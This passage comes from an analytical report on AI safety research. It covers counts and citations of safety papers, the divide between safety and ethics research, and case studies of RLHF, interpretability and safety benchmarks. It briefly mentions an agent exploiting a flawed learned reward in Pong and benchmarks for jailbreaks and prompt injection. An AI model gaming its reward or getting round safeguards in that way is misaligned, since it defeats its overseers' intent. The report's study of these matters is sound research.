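The value of the advice also depends on how many people follow it. One more team working on a popular problem may be useful, but the hundredth is probably less so. The reward compares ideas with others from the same model and does not depend on how many researchers receive similar suggestions. Tong and colleagues list recognising distinctive and diverse ideas as future work.

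If researchers started using such a judge to decide what to read, the papers it chose would gain readers and therefore citations. This would make its predictions more accurate even if its judgement had not improved, and a new judge trained on the later citation counts would learn the old one's preferences. To find out whether the judge can identify good research, someone would have to carry out the research for a random sample of the ideas it favoured and the ideas it rejected, then compare the results.

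## How much of AI research concerns safety, and how often is it cited?

A judge trained on citations, like the one Tong and colleagues built, will favour safety research only if safety papers are cited more than comparable papers on other subjects. Nobody seems to have published that comparison. Safety articles have more citations on average than AI articles in general, but the averages mix papers of different ages from very different journals and conferences. The number of safety papers is also hard to determine, because it changes several-fold depending on how safety is defined.

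### What counts as a safety paper

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) classified 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 by ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. They counted a paper as safety research if it was mainly about aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems to guard against misalignment (behaviour that departs from what people intend), misuse, loss of control or catastrophic risk. They put work on discrimination, privacy and similar harms in a separate ethics class, and work on the truthfulness and robustness of narrower systems in a reliability class. Under these definitions, 2,182 papers, or 3.1%, were safety research.

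The number of safety papers depends heavily on the definition of safety. Adding the 1,778 papers on fairness and discrimination and the 976 on privacy and surveillance would raise the count to 4,936. Leaving out interpretability, the largest safety topic with 761 papers, would lower it to 1,421. Counting only papers on controlling misaligned models, deception by models, tests for dangerous capabilities and biological risks would leave 28.

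Many individual classifications are debatable too. In Silva and Oduro's scheme, a paper on attacks against an image classifier counts as reliability research, while one on attacks against a language model counts as safety research. An older brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) counted robustness in general as safety, along with interpretability and reward learning, which teaches a system what its objective should be. It left out legal, political and social research.

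*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) also used a broad definition of safety, which covered robustness, uncertainty and explainability. Silva and Oduro found 1,882 of that study's safety papers in their own collection. Their first round of classification had put only 27% of these under safety, with 32% under general machine learning, 31% under reliability and 10% under ethics. Agreement was much higher for ethics, where 81% of the matched papers had the same label in both studies.

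### The main counts

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a CSET project, has published two analyses of safety research based on counts of articles worldwide. *The state of global AI safety research* covers 2017 to 2022, and *Still a drop in the bucket* covers 2018 to 2023. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers only generative AI papers from five companies and six American universities.

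| Study | Papers examined | Definition of safety | Classifier | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO, first analysis | AI articles in English, 2017–2022 | Very broad, including fairness and explainability | Model trained on staff labels | About 30,000 (2%) |
| ETO, second analysis | AI articles in English, 2018–2023 | The same | The same | About 45,000 (2%) |
| Roytburg and Miller | 102,329 papers from 12 conferences, 2020–2025 | Broad, but separate from ethics | Keywords, then a language model | 2,874 (2.8%), plus 609 on both safety and ethics |
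| Silva and Oduro | 69,290 papers from 10 conferences, 2020–2025 | Narrow | Language model, in two rounds | 2,182 (3.1%) |
| Strauss and colleagues | 9,439 generative AI papers, January 2020–March 2025 | Safety and reliability, including bias | Language model | 1,178 (12.5%) |

The last share is much higher partly because the definition includes reliability and partly because the study covers a popular type of AI at eleven leading institutions. ETO's total includes all kinds of AI research, much of it on applications such as medicine.

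ETO's newest tables, which cover 2019 to 2024, imply that just under 3% of AI research concerns safety. ETO's *AI safety* counts 11,829 articles with American authors, which is 21% of the total, so there are about 56,000 safety articles in all. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine, roughly 10% of AI research, so the whole field has about 2 million. But shares from different editions can't be reliably compared. The second analysis implies about 13,500 American safety articles, more than the newest tables contain, even though the newest tables replace 2018 with 2024, when far more articles were published. ETO changed its data on authors' affiliations between the two, and similar revisions could explain some of the apparent growth in safety's share.

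The conference data are better for judging growth, because Silva and Oduro applied one definition to every year. They found 34 safety papers in 2020 (0.5% of accepted papers), 160 in 2023 (1.5%), 580 in 2024 (4.0%) and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). In 2025, safety papers outnumbered ethics papers (1,213) for the first time.

These numbers depend on a judgement about each paper's purpose. The first round of classification found 3,172 possible safety papers, and the second removed almost a third of them because safety was only a minor part of the paper. A different language model made the same second-round decision for 85% of a sample of safety and ethics papers, but the agreement was only moderate after correcting for chance (0.46). The growth is too large for classification errors to explain, and it also appears in the first-round counts.

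The growth came mostly from work on language models, such as red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training. Agent foundations, the theory of how goal-directed systems reason, fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025 because the rest of the field grew. Silva and Oduro write that it "almost disappeared", but those percentages correspond to 6 papers in 2020 and 7 or 8 in 2025.

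### Do safety papers have more citations?

ETO provides the only direct comparison of citations. In its first analysis, the average safety article had 33 citations and the average AI article had 16. In the second, the averages were 28 and 16. ETO gives no medians, so a few highly cited articles could account for much of the difference. It also doesn't match articles by year or venue.

Differences in authorship explain some of the gap. Americans wrote or co-wrote 40% of the safety articles in the first analysis, but only 18% of AI articles in the same period, according to ETO's *The state of global AI research*. They also had a hand in 36% of the most cited tenth of AI articles, so an American article's chance of being in that tenth was about 20%, compared with 7.8% for other articles. If safety articles were otherwise ordinary, their larger American share would put

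$$0.40 \times 20\% + 0.60 \times 7.8\% \approx 12.7\%$$

of them in the top tenth instead of 10%. This is a real advantage, but probably too small to double the average.

The citation gap narrows further when safety and AI articles from the same institution are compared. Google's safety articles from 2019 to 2024 averaged 199.5 citations, while its AI articles from 2017 to 2022 averaged 198.1, according to an earlier table from ETO. The averages were 99.7 and 97.9 for Microsoft, 56.5 and 56.2 for Tsinghua University, 73.6 and 66.3 for Tencent, and 50.9 and 37.6 for the Chinese Academy of Sciences. All five gaps are much smaller than the gap between the overall averages. The comparison is rough because the years and editions don't match, but it suggests that safety articles are cited more partly because they come from institutions whose papers are often cited anyway.

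ETO's broad definition of safety research can also affect the average number of citations. Its prominent clusters include algorithmic fairness, explainable machine learning and gender bias. If papers on those topics are highly cited, they will raise the average even if papers on, say, deceptive models have few citations.

### Why a raw average misleads

Age has the opposite effect, because papers accumulate citations over time and most safety papers are very new. In Silva and Oduro's collection, 85% of the safety papers date from 2024 or 2025, compared with 49% of the others. Suppose every paper in the collection gained 10 citations a year, and someone counted them when the 2025 papers had one year's worth and the 2020 papers had six. The safety papers would average about 17 citations and the others about 29, so safety papers would have 40% fewer citations solely because they are newer.

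This may be why ETO's average for safety fell from 33 to 28 between its two analyses while the average for all AI stayed at 16. The second analysis dropped 2017 and added 2023, when safety research grew unusually fast. The newer articles might also have been cited less than older ones were at the same age, and the averages don't show which explanation is right.

A single paper can also distort an average. Strauss and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations, was apparently missing from their data. Those citations would raise the mean for all 1,178 safety and reliability papers by 11. For comparison, the six universities' generative AI papers averaged 22 citations.

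The remaining studies don't show whether safety papers are cited more or less than other AI papers. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) reports that papers on the safety of language models averaged 47.8 citations if they didn't introduce a benchmark, and fewer if they did, but it doesn't compare them with papers on other subjects. Strauss and colleagues modelled a paper's chance of being in the most cited 1%, taking into account whether it was about safety and whether it came from a company or a university. They report that company authorship raised the odds about 4.5-fold, but they don't report the effect of being a safety paper.

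There is no published like-for-like comparison of citations to safety papers and other AI papers using means, medians or top-decile shares. Making one would not be difficult once Silva and Oduro release their labels, as they plan to do. Each paper could be ranked by citations among all the papers from the same conference and year. If safety papers were cited like other papers, about 128 of the 1,282 from 2025 would fall in the top tenth. A count of 200 would show a clear advantage, and the result would not depend on one extremely popular paper. Repeating the count with the reliability class included would show whether the result depends on how safety is defined.

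### Who writes the most cited safety papers

ETO ranks safety articles against other safety articles from the same year, so an article's age doesn't affect comparisons between countries. The last column below shows the share of each country's safety articles from 2019 to 2024 that are in the most cited tenth.

| Country | Safety articles | Citations per article | Articles in the top tenth | Share in the top tenth |
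|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 48.1 | 1,643 | 13.9% |
| China | 6,772 | 35.5 | 916 | 13.5% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 32.3 | 264 | 10.2% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 37.8 | 313 | 12.7% |
| India | 2,327 | 13.0 | 100 | 4.3% |
| Canada | 1,486 | 39.8 | 209 | 14.1% |
| Australia | 1,186 | 50.9 | 230 | 19.4% |

American articles averaged a third more citations than Chinese ones, but the two had almost the same chance of reaching the top tenth. China's annual output grew by 365% over the period and America's by 66%, so Chinese articles are newer on average and have had less time to be cited. The United States still produced the largest share of top articles, at 30%, compared with 16% for China.

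The American share was 58% in ETO's first analysis and 44% in the second. China's share also fell, from 20% to 18% and then 16%. Other countries' shares may have grown, or the changes to ETO's affiliation data may have lowered the American and Chinese figures.

Tsinghua had the most articles in the top tenth (145), followed by Carnegie Mellon (126), Google (119), Stanford (93) and Berkeley (87). Of the ten institutions with the most safety articles, Google had the highest proportion in the top tenth, about a third of its 363 articles.

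The ranking is different for generative AI. Strauss and colleagues divided each paper's citations among institutions according to their share of its authors. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety and reliability research than any of the six universities. Companies also devoted 16% of their generative AI papers to the subject, compared with 12% for the universities. But Gnewuch and Ruas found that company papers on any subject tend to have more citations, so the lead isn't specific to safety.

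Research by Anthropic and OpenAI is also easy to miss because they publish much of it on their own websites. The citation database that Strauss and colleagues used contained no Anthropic papers until the team added them.

### How separate are safety and ethics research?

Researchers in safety and in ethics both want to prevent AI from causing harm, but they seldom write papers together. Roytburg and Miller measured this with 6,442 papers from twelve conferences. They labelled each paper by its proportion of safety and ethics keywords, gave each author a combined score, and linked co-authors in a network. To keep the network from being very sparse, they included only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

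They found that 83.1% of collaborations were within one field. The rate was 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. Both are below the overall figure because a collaboration between the fields counts once in the overall rate but is included in both fields' rates. These percentages imply that, of every 100 collaborations, about 47 were within safety, 36 within ethics and 17 between the two. If authors had picked partners regardless of field, about half of all collaborations would have been between the fields.

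Authors can also be connected indirectly, through a chain of co-authors. Roytburg and Miller found that 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher were connected within five links, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the authors' labels at random. The two groups are therefore more separated than they would be by chance, but only moderately on this measure.

The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, lay on 58.0% of the shortest chains between safety and ethics. Roytburg and Miller take this as a sign that contact between the fields is fragile. But the figure was still 52.9% when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled, so most of the concentration comes from a few prolific authors who would connect the network however it was divided.

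Two other details make the divide look smaller. Just over half of the 4,564 authors had a mixed score, meaning their papers contained keywords from both fields. And since Silva and Oduro assigned about a third of the matched safety papers to general machine learning, some of the "safety" authors may work on other subjects that share safety's vocabulary. Researchers in most specialties probably tend to collaborate within their own field, so it would help to know how often ethics researchers collaborate with machine-learning researchers in general, or how often vision specialists collaborate with language specialists.

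The two fields also differ in where they publish and what evidence they use. Silva and Oduro found only 63 of their 2,182 safety papers at the three ethics conferences, while about two thirds of ethics papers appeared at general conferences. About 1% of safety papers used data from human participants, compared with 10% of ethics papers. Harm to people or social groups was mentioned in 11% of safety abstracts and 78% of ethics abstracts.

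Silva and Oduro argue that the field's idea of safety leaves out harm to Black people in particular. None of the safety abstracts named Black or African-diaspora communities, though they acknowledge that this is partly because they classed most research on social bias as ethics. Only 3 of the 254 papers that focused on race described the harm in terms of safety, and this result depends less on their definition because they recorded each abstract's vocabulary separately from its class. Some of the other papers on race had found that safety measures themselves caused harm, for example when filters for toxic language worked badly for speakers of African American English.

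Co-authorship doesn't show whether safety researchers read or cite ethics research. Roytburg and Miller chose it because citations are a noisy sign of collaboration, and the choice is reasonable for their purpose. Measuring how much each field influences the other would require counting the citations between them and comparing that count with the number expected from the size and age of each literature.

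## Which safety research has become a foundation for other work?

Average citation counts don't show whether anyone built on a particular piece of safety research, so this section examines three well-known lines of work: reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), interpretability research, and benchmarks for the safety of language models. Each addressed a different problem and was useful in a different way to the people who adopted it.

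### Learning a reward from human choices

Reinforcement learning needs a reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to use reinforcement learning for tasks where nobody can write down a reward. A video game has a score, but cleaning a table or scrambling an egg has no obvious formula for success. A system trained on a crude substitute formula may score well without doing what people want. They linked this problem to wider concerns about AI systems whose objectives don't match human values.

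People can often recognise good behaviour even if they can't program or demonstrate it. But a system may need thousands of hours of practice, too many for people to grade. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained a second network, the reward model, to predict people's judgements and do most of the grading.

To train the reward model, a person watches two clips of the system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. The reward model gives the clips total rewards of $R_1$ and $R_2$, and the predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 is

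$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}.$$

The reward model predicts how likely a person is to prefer one clip over another using the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and works much like chess ratings. The prediction depends only on the difference between the two clips' rewards. If one clip's reward is higher by 1, the person should prefer it 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, 95% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the choices people made.

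Ordinary reinforcement learning then trains the system to earn as much of the predicted reward as possible. In the 2017 experiments both processes ran at once, so people kept judging the system's latest behaviour.

With 700 human comparisons, the method nearly matched training on the true reward in a set of simulated robotics tasks. Results on Atari games were mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. A simulated robot also learned to do backflips, for which no reward existed, from 900 comparisons made in under an hour. Human judgement had become cheap enough to use. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons for an Atari game would cost about \$36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about \$25 for computing.

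Earlier systems had learned rewards from preferences, but on much simpler tasks. The 2017 paper's main contribution was to make this work with deep neural networks. Its experiments also showed that a learned reward model can miss part of the goal. In one test, Christiano and colleagues replaced people's choices with automatic ones based on the game's true score. When all of this feedback came at the start of training, a system playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to extremely long rallies.

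### From backflips to InstructGPT

OpenAI researchers next tried the method on language models, first to continue text in a given style and then to summarise text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended it to the full range of requests that customers made to GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model at the time. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word on web pages, which isn't the same as doing what a user asks. For example, when given a prompt in French requesting a story about a time-travelling frog, GPT-3 responded with ideas for other stories.

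Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to a set of prompts. The researchers trained GPT-3 on these answers. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons, so this quickly produced data for the reward model. The resulting models were called InstructGPT.

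| | 2017 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| What people judged | Pairs of short video clips | Rankings of four to nine written answers |
| How the reward model learned | From pairwise preferences | The same |
| Starting point for reinforcement learning | An untrained network | GPT-3 after training on demonstrations |
| When people gave feedback | Throughout training | Mostly before reinforcement learning |
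| Penalty for moving away from the starting model | No | Yes |
| Continued practice on general text | No | Yes, in the main version |

The penalty reduces the risk that training will exploit mistakes in the reward model, as it did in Pong. If $r(y)$ is the reward model's score for an answer $y$, the model instead tries to maximise

$$r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)},$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the probability it now gives the answer, $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability it gave before reinforcement learning, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\beta = 0.1$, an answer that has become 100 times as likely loses 0.46 points. An odd answer therefore has to earn a much higher score before the model will produce it often.

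Contractors preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of the task. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. According to Ouyang and colleagues' figures, training the largest model on demonstrations and then by reinforcement learning took only 1.8% as much computation as training GPT-3.

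The safety results were less impressive. On tasks that required the model to use only the information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of its answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when the prompt asked it to be respectful, but no fewer without that request, and it was more toxic than GPT-3 when users asked for toxic text. Its answers were no less biased than GPT-3's. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that its greatest limitation may be that it usually follows instructions even when they could lead to harm. This is roughly what one would expect from RLHF, since the contractors had put helpfulness first when making the training data.

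RLHF also made the model worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues call such a loss an "alignment tax" and warn that a technique that causes a large loss might not be adopted. They removed most of the loss by also training the model on text like GPT-3's original training data.

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) announced that InstructGPT models were now the default in the company's service for developers, and credited its alignment research. The method's first major adopter had therefore helped to develop it, and gained a product that its own contractors clearly preferred.

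### What is left of the 2017 method

RLHF soon became common well beyond OpenAI. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) calls it a standard paradigm for aligning language models, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) devotes a chapter to it. Researchers have also replaced several of its parts.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), from 2023, needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. It relies on a property of the penalised objective above. The model that maximises this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives

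$$r(y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + c,$$

where $c$ is the same for every answer to a given prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so $c$ cancels out. The model's own probabilities can therefore take the place of the reward, and training can fit them directly to people's choices.

*Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes DPO as much easier to implement and tune than RLHF, and as a standard alternative for open-weight models. However, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* cites studies in which properly tuned RLHF outperformed DPO.

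Other methods change where the judgements come from. In Constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. This requires less human labelling, but the result depends on how good the principles are. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the setting for methods such as DAPO and GSPO, replaces human preferences with automatic checks. *Wisdom of the Crowd* (2025) cites DeepSeek-R1 as an example of a model trained this way.

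According to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), developers now combine RLHF or DPO with verifiable rewards and further training on selected answers. Human preferences are therefore now one of several sources of training data. The most lasting part of the 2017 paper is its use of pairwise comparisons, which DPO keeps while dropping the reinforcement learning.

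### Did RLHF mainly speed up products?

RLHF spread partly because it was useful, and that usefulness is also the main objection to it. Safety research that makes models more capable or profitable as a side effect (a capabilities externality) may hasten the dangers it was meant to prevent. In early 2023 Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper, defended his work on RLHF in an online post, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, and the discussion below it contains a long exchange with critics.

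Christiano argued that researchers must solve basic alignment problems before they can make progress on harder ones. Before 2017, many researchers thought training AI systems on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they had little interest in what might go wrong with it. More ambitious proposals, in which AI systems help people judge work they can't assess alone, also rely on learning from human judgements. Ouyang and colleagues make a similar point and mention a project that used RLHF to produce summaries of whole books, which are hard for people to check.

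Christiano also thought that RLHF had made little difference to profits so far. He argued that training on demonstrations worked nearly as well, and that others would have developed RLHF anyway as it became more valuable.

One critic strongly disagreed, writing shortly after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. The critic estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as about \$10 billion of investment in AI capabilities, and attributed most of its success to RLHF. Christiano gave more weight to OpenAI releasing it as a conversational assistant that anyone could easily try. Another commenter agreed that the free and convenient interface was the main attraction.

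Part of the disagreement was about scale. The critic estimated total AI investment in 2023 at \$200–500 billion, so \$10 billion would be 2–5% of it. Christiano was willing to accept an increase of that size, and guessed that it would bring forward artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what people can) by one or two weeks. The critic thought this money would do several times as much harm as other AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards general intelligence. Neither side had measurements to support these estimates.

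The commenters looked for evidence in two earlier OpenAI models: text-davinci-002, trained without a reward model, and text-davinci-003, trained with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement. But the models' training data may also have differed, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of RLHF.

Ouyang and colleagues' experiment is more informative because both models started from the same version of GPT-3. Contractors preferred the RLHF model to the one trained only on demonstrations about 73% of the time, which counts against Christiano's view that demonstrations work nearly as well. However, the RLHF model had also learned from rankings on 33,000 prompts, while the demonstrations covered only about 13,000. Some of the gap might have disappeared if the contractors had spent the extra time writing more demonstrations. The contractors' preferences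 also don't show how many customers would have paid for the RLHF model.

Christiano claims that others would have developed RLHF anyway, but a critic pointed out that if the early work made no difference to what eventually happened, it did neither harm nor good. Christiano replied that doing something sooner still matters. But an earlier start gave companies a more useful product sooner, as well as giving safety researchers more time to study the method. The critics have the stronger evidence, which is that RLHF helped products. Christiano's best argument is that RLHF made later safety research possible, and the value of that research is much harder to estimate.

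### Interpretability is widely cited but rarely drives the most cited work

Interpretability researchers hope to find faults in models that ordinary tests miss. Critics often say their findings don't help anyone build better models. *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) examined this criticism for natural language processing. The study included any paper that mainly aimed to understand more deeply how language systems behave or work internally. This definition is much broader than safety, so the results describe the influence of interpretability and analysis research in general.

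Mosbach and colleagues began with every paper from two leading conferences, ACL and EMNLP, between 2018 and 2023. They added the papers that these cited and the papers that cited them, for a total of 185,384. They used a classifier to assign the added papers to subfields. It was only moderately accurate overall, but in two checks it correctly separated interpretability from other work 78% and 88% of the time.

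One citation analysis measured how often a randomly chosen interpretability paper had more citations than a randomly chosen paper from another subfield in the same year. Comparing papers from the same year avoids the differences in age that make raw averages for safety research misleading, and a few extremely popular papers can't distort the result. A score above 50% favours interpretability. Interpretability papers from 2023 scored 57.1% against machine translation papers, and only papers on ethics and on large language models did better than interpretability that year.

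Interpretability papers, like those in other subfields, received most of their citations from outside their own subfield. Mosbach and colleagues measured how central each paper was, meaning how often it lay on the shortest chain of citations between two others. The median interpretability paper was more central than the median paper in every other subfield except large language models.

They also surveyed 138 people, 61% of whom didn't work on interpretability. Among these outsiders, 60% said that interpretability research gave them ideas, and 65% said that it changed their understanding of what models can and can't do. Most respondents thought that progress since 2019 would have been slower without it, but not impossible. Those who knew the field best tended to rate its effect on progress lower. Respondents saw it as more important for research on reasoning and bias than for engineering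 large language models, for which 31% considered it unimportant.

The survey's results are probably biased towards interpretability, because people who care about a subject are more likely to answer questions about it. The survey also provides little evidence about industry, since doctoral students made up 41% of the respondents and only one respondent was an industry practitioner who wasn't a researcher.

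To see how the findings were used, Mosbach and colleagues annotated the titles and abstracts of 556 papers from the citation data. Of these, 456 came from other subfields and had been strongly influenced by one of the ten most cited interpretability papers, according to labels from the database Semantic Scholar. More than a third of the 456 proposed new methods. Some drew on analyses of how models learn from examples in a prompt and used them to choose better examples. Others used tests for stereotypes to develop ways of reducing bias.

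The other 100 papers were the 50 most cited in interpretability and the 50 most cited outside it. Those outside it mostly introduced popular models, datasets and methods, and they often cited interpretability research, but 28 of the 50 showed no strong influence from any interpretability paper. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that highly influential work in other subfields acknowledges interpretability findings but probably isn't driven by them.

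This is a reasonable reading, though the remaining 22 papers showed a strong influence, which is a large share for a single subfield. The same count for another subject, such as machine translation, would help. Timing may also have played a part. The 50 papers include the language model BART and the question-answering dataset HotpotQA, which appeared before much of the interpretability research in the study, so their creators couldn't have used it.

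The gap between being cited and driving new work is still consistent with what respondents said was missing. A quarter of those who answered this question wanted a more unified picture of how models work, and the next most common complaints were that findings weren't useful in practice, didn't improve models or didn't tell people what to do. RLHF gave developers a procedure they could run, whereas an interpretability paper more often gives them an explanation that someone else has to work out how to use.

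Mosbach and colleagues' evidence ends in 2024. It includes interpretability papers from the main machine-learning conferences only if papers in their collection cited them, and it largely misses research that companies such as Anthropic publish on their own websites. Interpretability has grown since then, and it was the largest safety topic in Silva and Oduro's collection of conference papers up to 2025. A 2026 analysis of Qwen's layers contributed to the debate over why random rewards improved the model, but it didn't produce a better training method. Neither the growth in papers nor this one example can show whether interpretability now shapes the most widely used models more than it did in 2024.

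### Which safety benchmarks attract citations?

*Benchmark of Benchmarks* covers 31 safety benchmarks for language models from the two years after ChatGPT's release. Twelve concern jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards), 13 concern hallucinations (false statements a model presents as fact) and six concern prompt injection (hidden instructions in material a model reads). For comparison, the researchers collected 382 papers on the same topics that didn't introduce a benchmark.

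Benchmark papers were about twice as likely to have a public code repository (87% compared with 44%). Two doctoral researchers independently tried to run each benchmark's example scripts, with a four-hour limit on setup and debugging. When their results differed, the study used the better one. The numbers below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Result | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Ran without changes | 12 |
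| Ran after changes | 9 |
| Had code that didn't run | 3 |
| Had a repository without code | 3 |
| Had no usable public repository | 4 |

*Benchmark of Benchmarks* covers 31 benchmarks, 24 of which provided code. Of those 24, 12 ran without modification. The paper reports this as 39% of repositories, but that percentage is based on all 31 benchmarks, including those with no repository. The most common problems were incompatible versions of other software and file locations that existed only on the authors' computers.

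Such problems can affect results as well as waste time. Six repositories didn't work properly with current versions of OpenAI's programming library, and the two testers fixed them in different ways. Two papers could therefore report scores on the same benchmark after running different code, so their scores might not be comparable. The study doesn't show how much the scores would change.

No central record exists of who uses a benchmark, so the researchers used citations per day as a substitute and found no significant difference between benchmarks and the other safety papers. Benchmarks did attract more stars on GitHub. A randomly chosen benchmark repository had more stars than a randomly chosen repository from the other group about 67% of the time, with ties counted as half.

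Among the benchmarks, citations per day correlated most strongly with author reputation, measured by the highest h-index among a benchmark's authors (a correlation of 0.71). Readers may pay more attention to authors they already know, a form of cumulative advantage, or well-known researchers may make better benchmarks. The data can't separate these explanations. Company involvement made no visible difference, unlike in Gnewuch and Ruas's much larger comparison of papers by funder.

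Benchmarks with code that ran also had significantly higher citation rates than those with no accessible code. The same was true of benchmarks whose code ran unchanged, but not of those whose code needed changes. This suggests researchers prefer a benchmark they can use immediately, but the evidence is limited because at most seven benchmarks had no accessible code, and the study found no significant difference in citation rates between benchmarks whose code ran and those whose code didn't.

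Citation rates had no significant relation to code quality, which the researchers measured with automated checks of style, complexity and ease of maintenance. With only 27 repositories, a correlation would need to be about 0.38 to be significant even in a single test, and the study ran many tests. It could therefore have missed a moderate preference for well-written code. A lack of preference would be unsurprising, though, because style matters mainly to people who have to modify the code, and a researcher who only wants a score can see at once whether it runs.

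### What the three cases have in common

People outside safety research could use all three kinds of work for their own purposes, without having to share the original researchers' concerns about safety. RLHF gave OpenAI a more helpful product for a small fraction of the cost of training a larger model. Interpretability gave other researchers ideas and explanations, and benchmarks with working code saved them from building their own tests. RLHF offered the largest immediate gain and was also the most widely adopted in everyday practice.

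These three famous lines of safety research all had an immediate practical benefit, but this is weak evidence that the benefit caused their success, because many forgotten methods may have offered similar benefits. If 80% of all safety research had some practical use, three lines of work picked at random would all have a practical use about half the time ($0.8^3 = 0.51$). The benchmark study has less of this problem because it included every benchmark its researchers could find in its three topics, popular or not.

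A better test would start with all the safety papers from a given year, such as the 160 that Silva and Oduro found for 2023. Researchers could record what each paper offered potential users before looking at what happened to it, then compare the later use of papers with and without a practical benefit. They would need to wait a long time, because a method can take years to reach a major product. RLHF was shown to work on simulated robots and Atari games in 2017, but OpenAI didn't make it part of its standard language models until nearly five years later. Researchers who checked after three years would probably have counted it as a method that hadn't reached a major product.

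## Does the pursuit of impact favour research that makes AI safer?

OpenAI adopted RLHF largely because it made language models more helpful, and some aspects of their safety improved as well. The pursuit of impact can therefore reward work that improves safety. It is less clear that this pursuit rewards differential safety progress, which is improvement in safety beyond what greater capability brings. A new model might make fewer dangerous mistakes only because it understands questions better. It would be safer in that respect, but its developer would have built it anyway, and its greater ability may create new dangers.

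### The case for pessimism

There is a simple argument for expecting researchers to neglect differential progress. Researchers and developers adopt what helps their own results, and improving capability helps most of them. Much of the benefit of safety goes to other people, so researchers and developers will adopt too little of the safety work that doesn't also improve capability.

The claim about self-interest is largely true. Nearly all the heavily cited papers that Birhane and colleagues read emphasised performance, and most of the methods that reached training frameworks fixed a failure that someone had run into. But researchers differ in what they consider a good result. Someone writing about jailbreaks needs a jailbreak benchmark and an existing defence to compare against, and adopts them out of the same self-interest that leads others to adopt GSPO. Demand for these benchmarks and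 defences grows with the number of safety papers. Self-interest is a bigger obstacle when safety work has to reach people outside the field, such as a team training a commercial model.

Gains in capability help almost everyone, because a better base model is useful for medicine, law and translation alike. They can also help safety. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, a guide to analysing the most extreme risks from AI, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) note that pretraining makes models more robust as well as more accurate, and that an AI system that understands its surroundings better is less likely to cause damage by accident. They add that a more capable system can also do more harm if someone misuses it or loses control of it. Pursuing capability therefore produces some safety, but this does not settle the question of differential progress, which is whether safety improves faster than capability.

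The economic argument depends mainly on the claim that other people receive much of the benefit. Suppose a safety measure costs a company $3 million and lowers the chance of a serious accident by one percentage point. The accident would cost the company $100 million and everyone else $900 million. On average, the measure saves society $10 million, but only $1 million of that goes to the company, so the measure isn't worth buying for the company.

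Customers and governments can change this calculation. A bank won't buy an assistant that reveals customers' account details, so the seller loses money by neglecting the problem. If lost sales and legal liability made the company bear half of other people's losses, the measure would save it $5.5 million and be worth the price. Research can have the same effect by making safety cheaper, which Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend as a long-term strategy. If the measure cost less than $1 million, the company would buy it without any regulation.

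These pressures work best when people can see the harm, trace it to a company and make the company pay. They work badly when a disaster would cost more than the company owns, or when harm emerges slowly and has many causes. The pessimistic argument is therefore most convincing for protection against rare catastrophes and least convincing for everyday reliability, which developers can sell.

### Judging a method by its side effects

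Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest that researchers check whether a method brings differential progress by measuring how much it improves performance on a specific safety goal, such as detecting unusual inputs, and how much it improves general capability, such as accuracy on ordinary tasks. The improvement in general capability is the method's capabilities externality.

The relation between safety and capability in existing models provides a baseline. Suppose that each extra point of capability usually comes with $b$ extra points of safety. If a method raises safety by $\Delta s$ and capability by $\Delta c$, its differential gain is

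$$\Delta s - b\,\Delta c.$$

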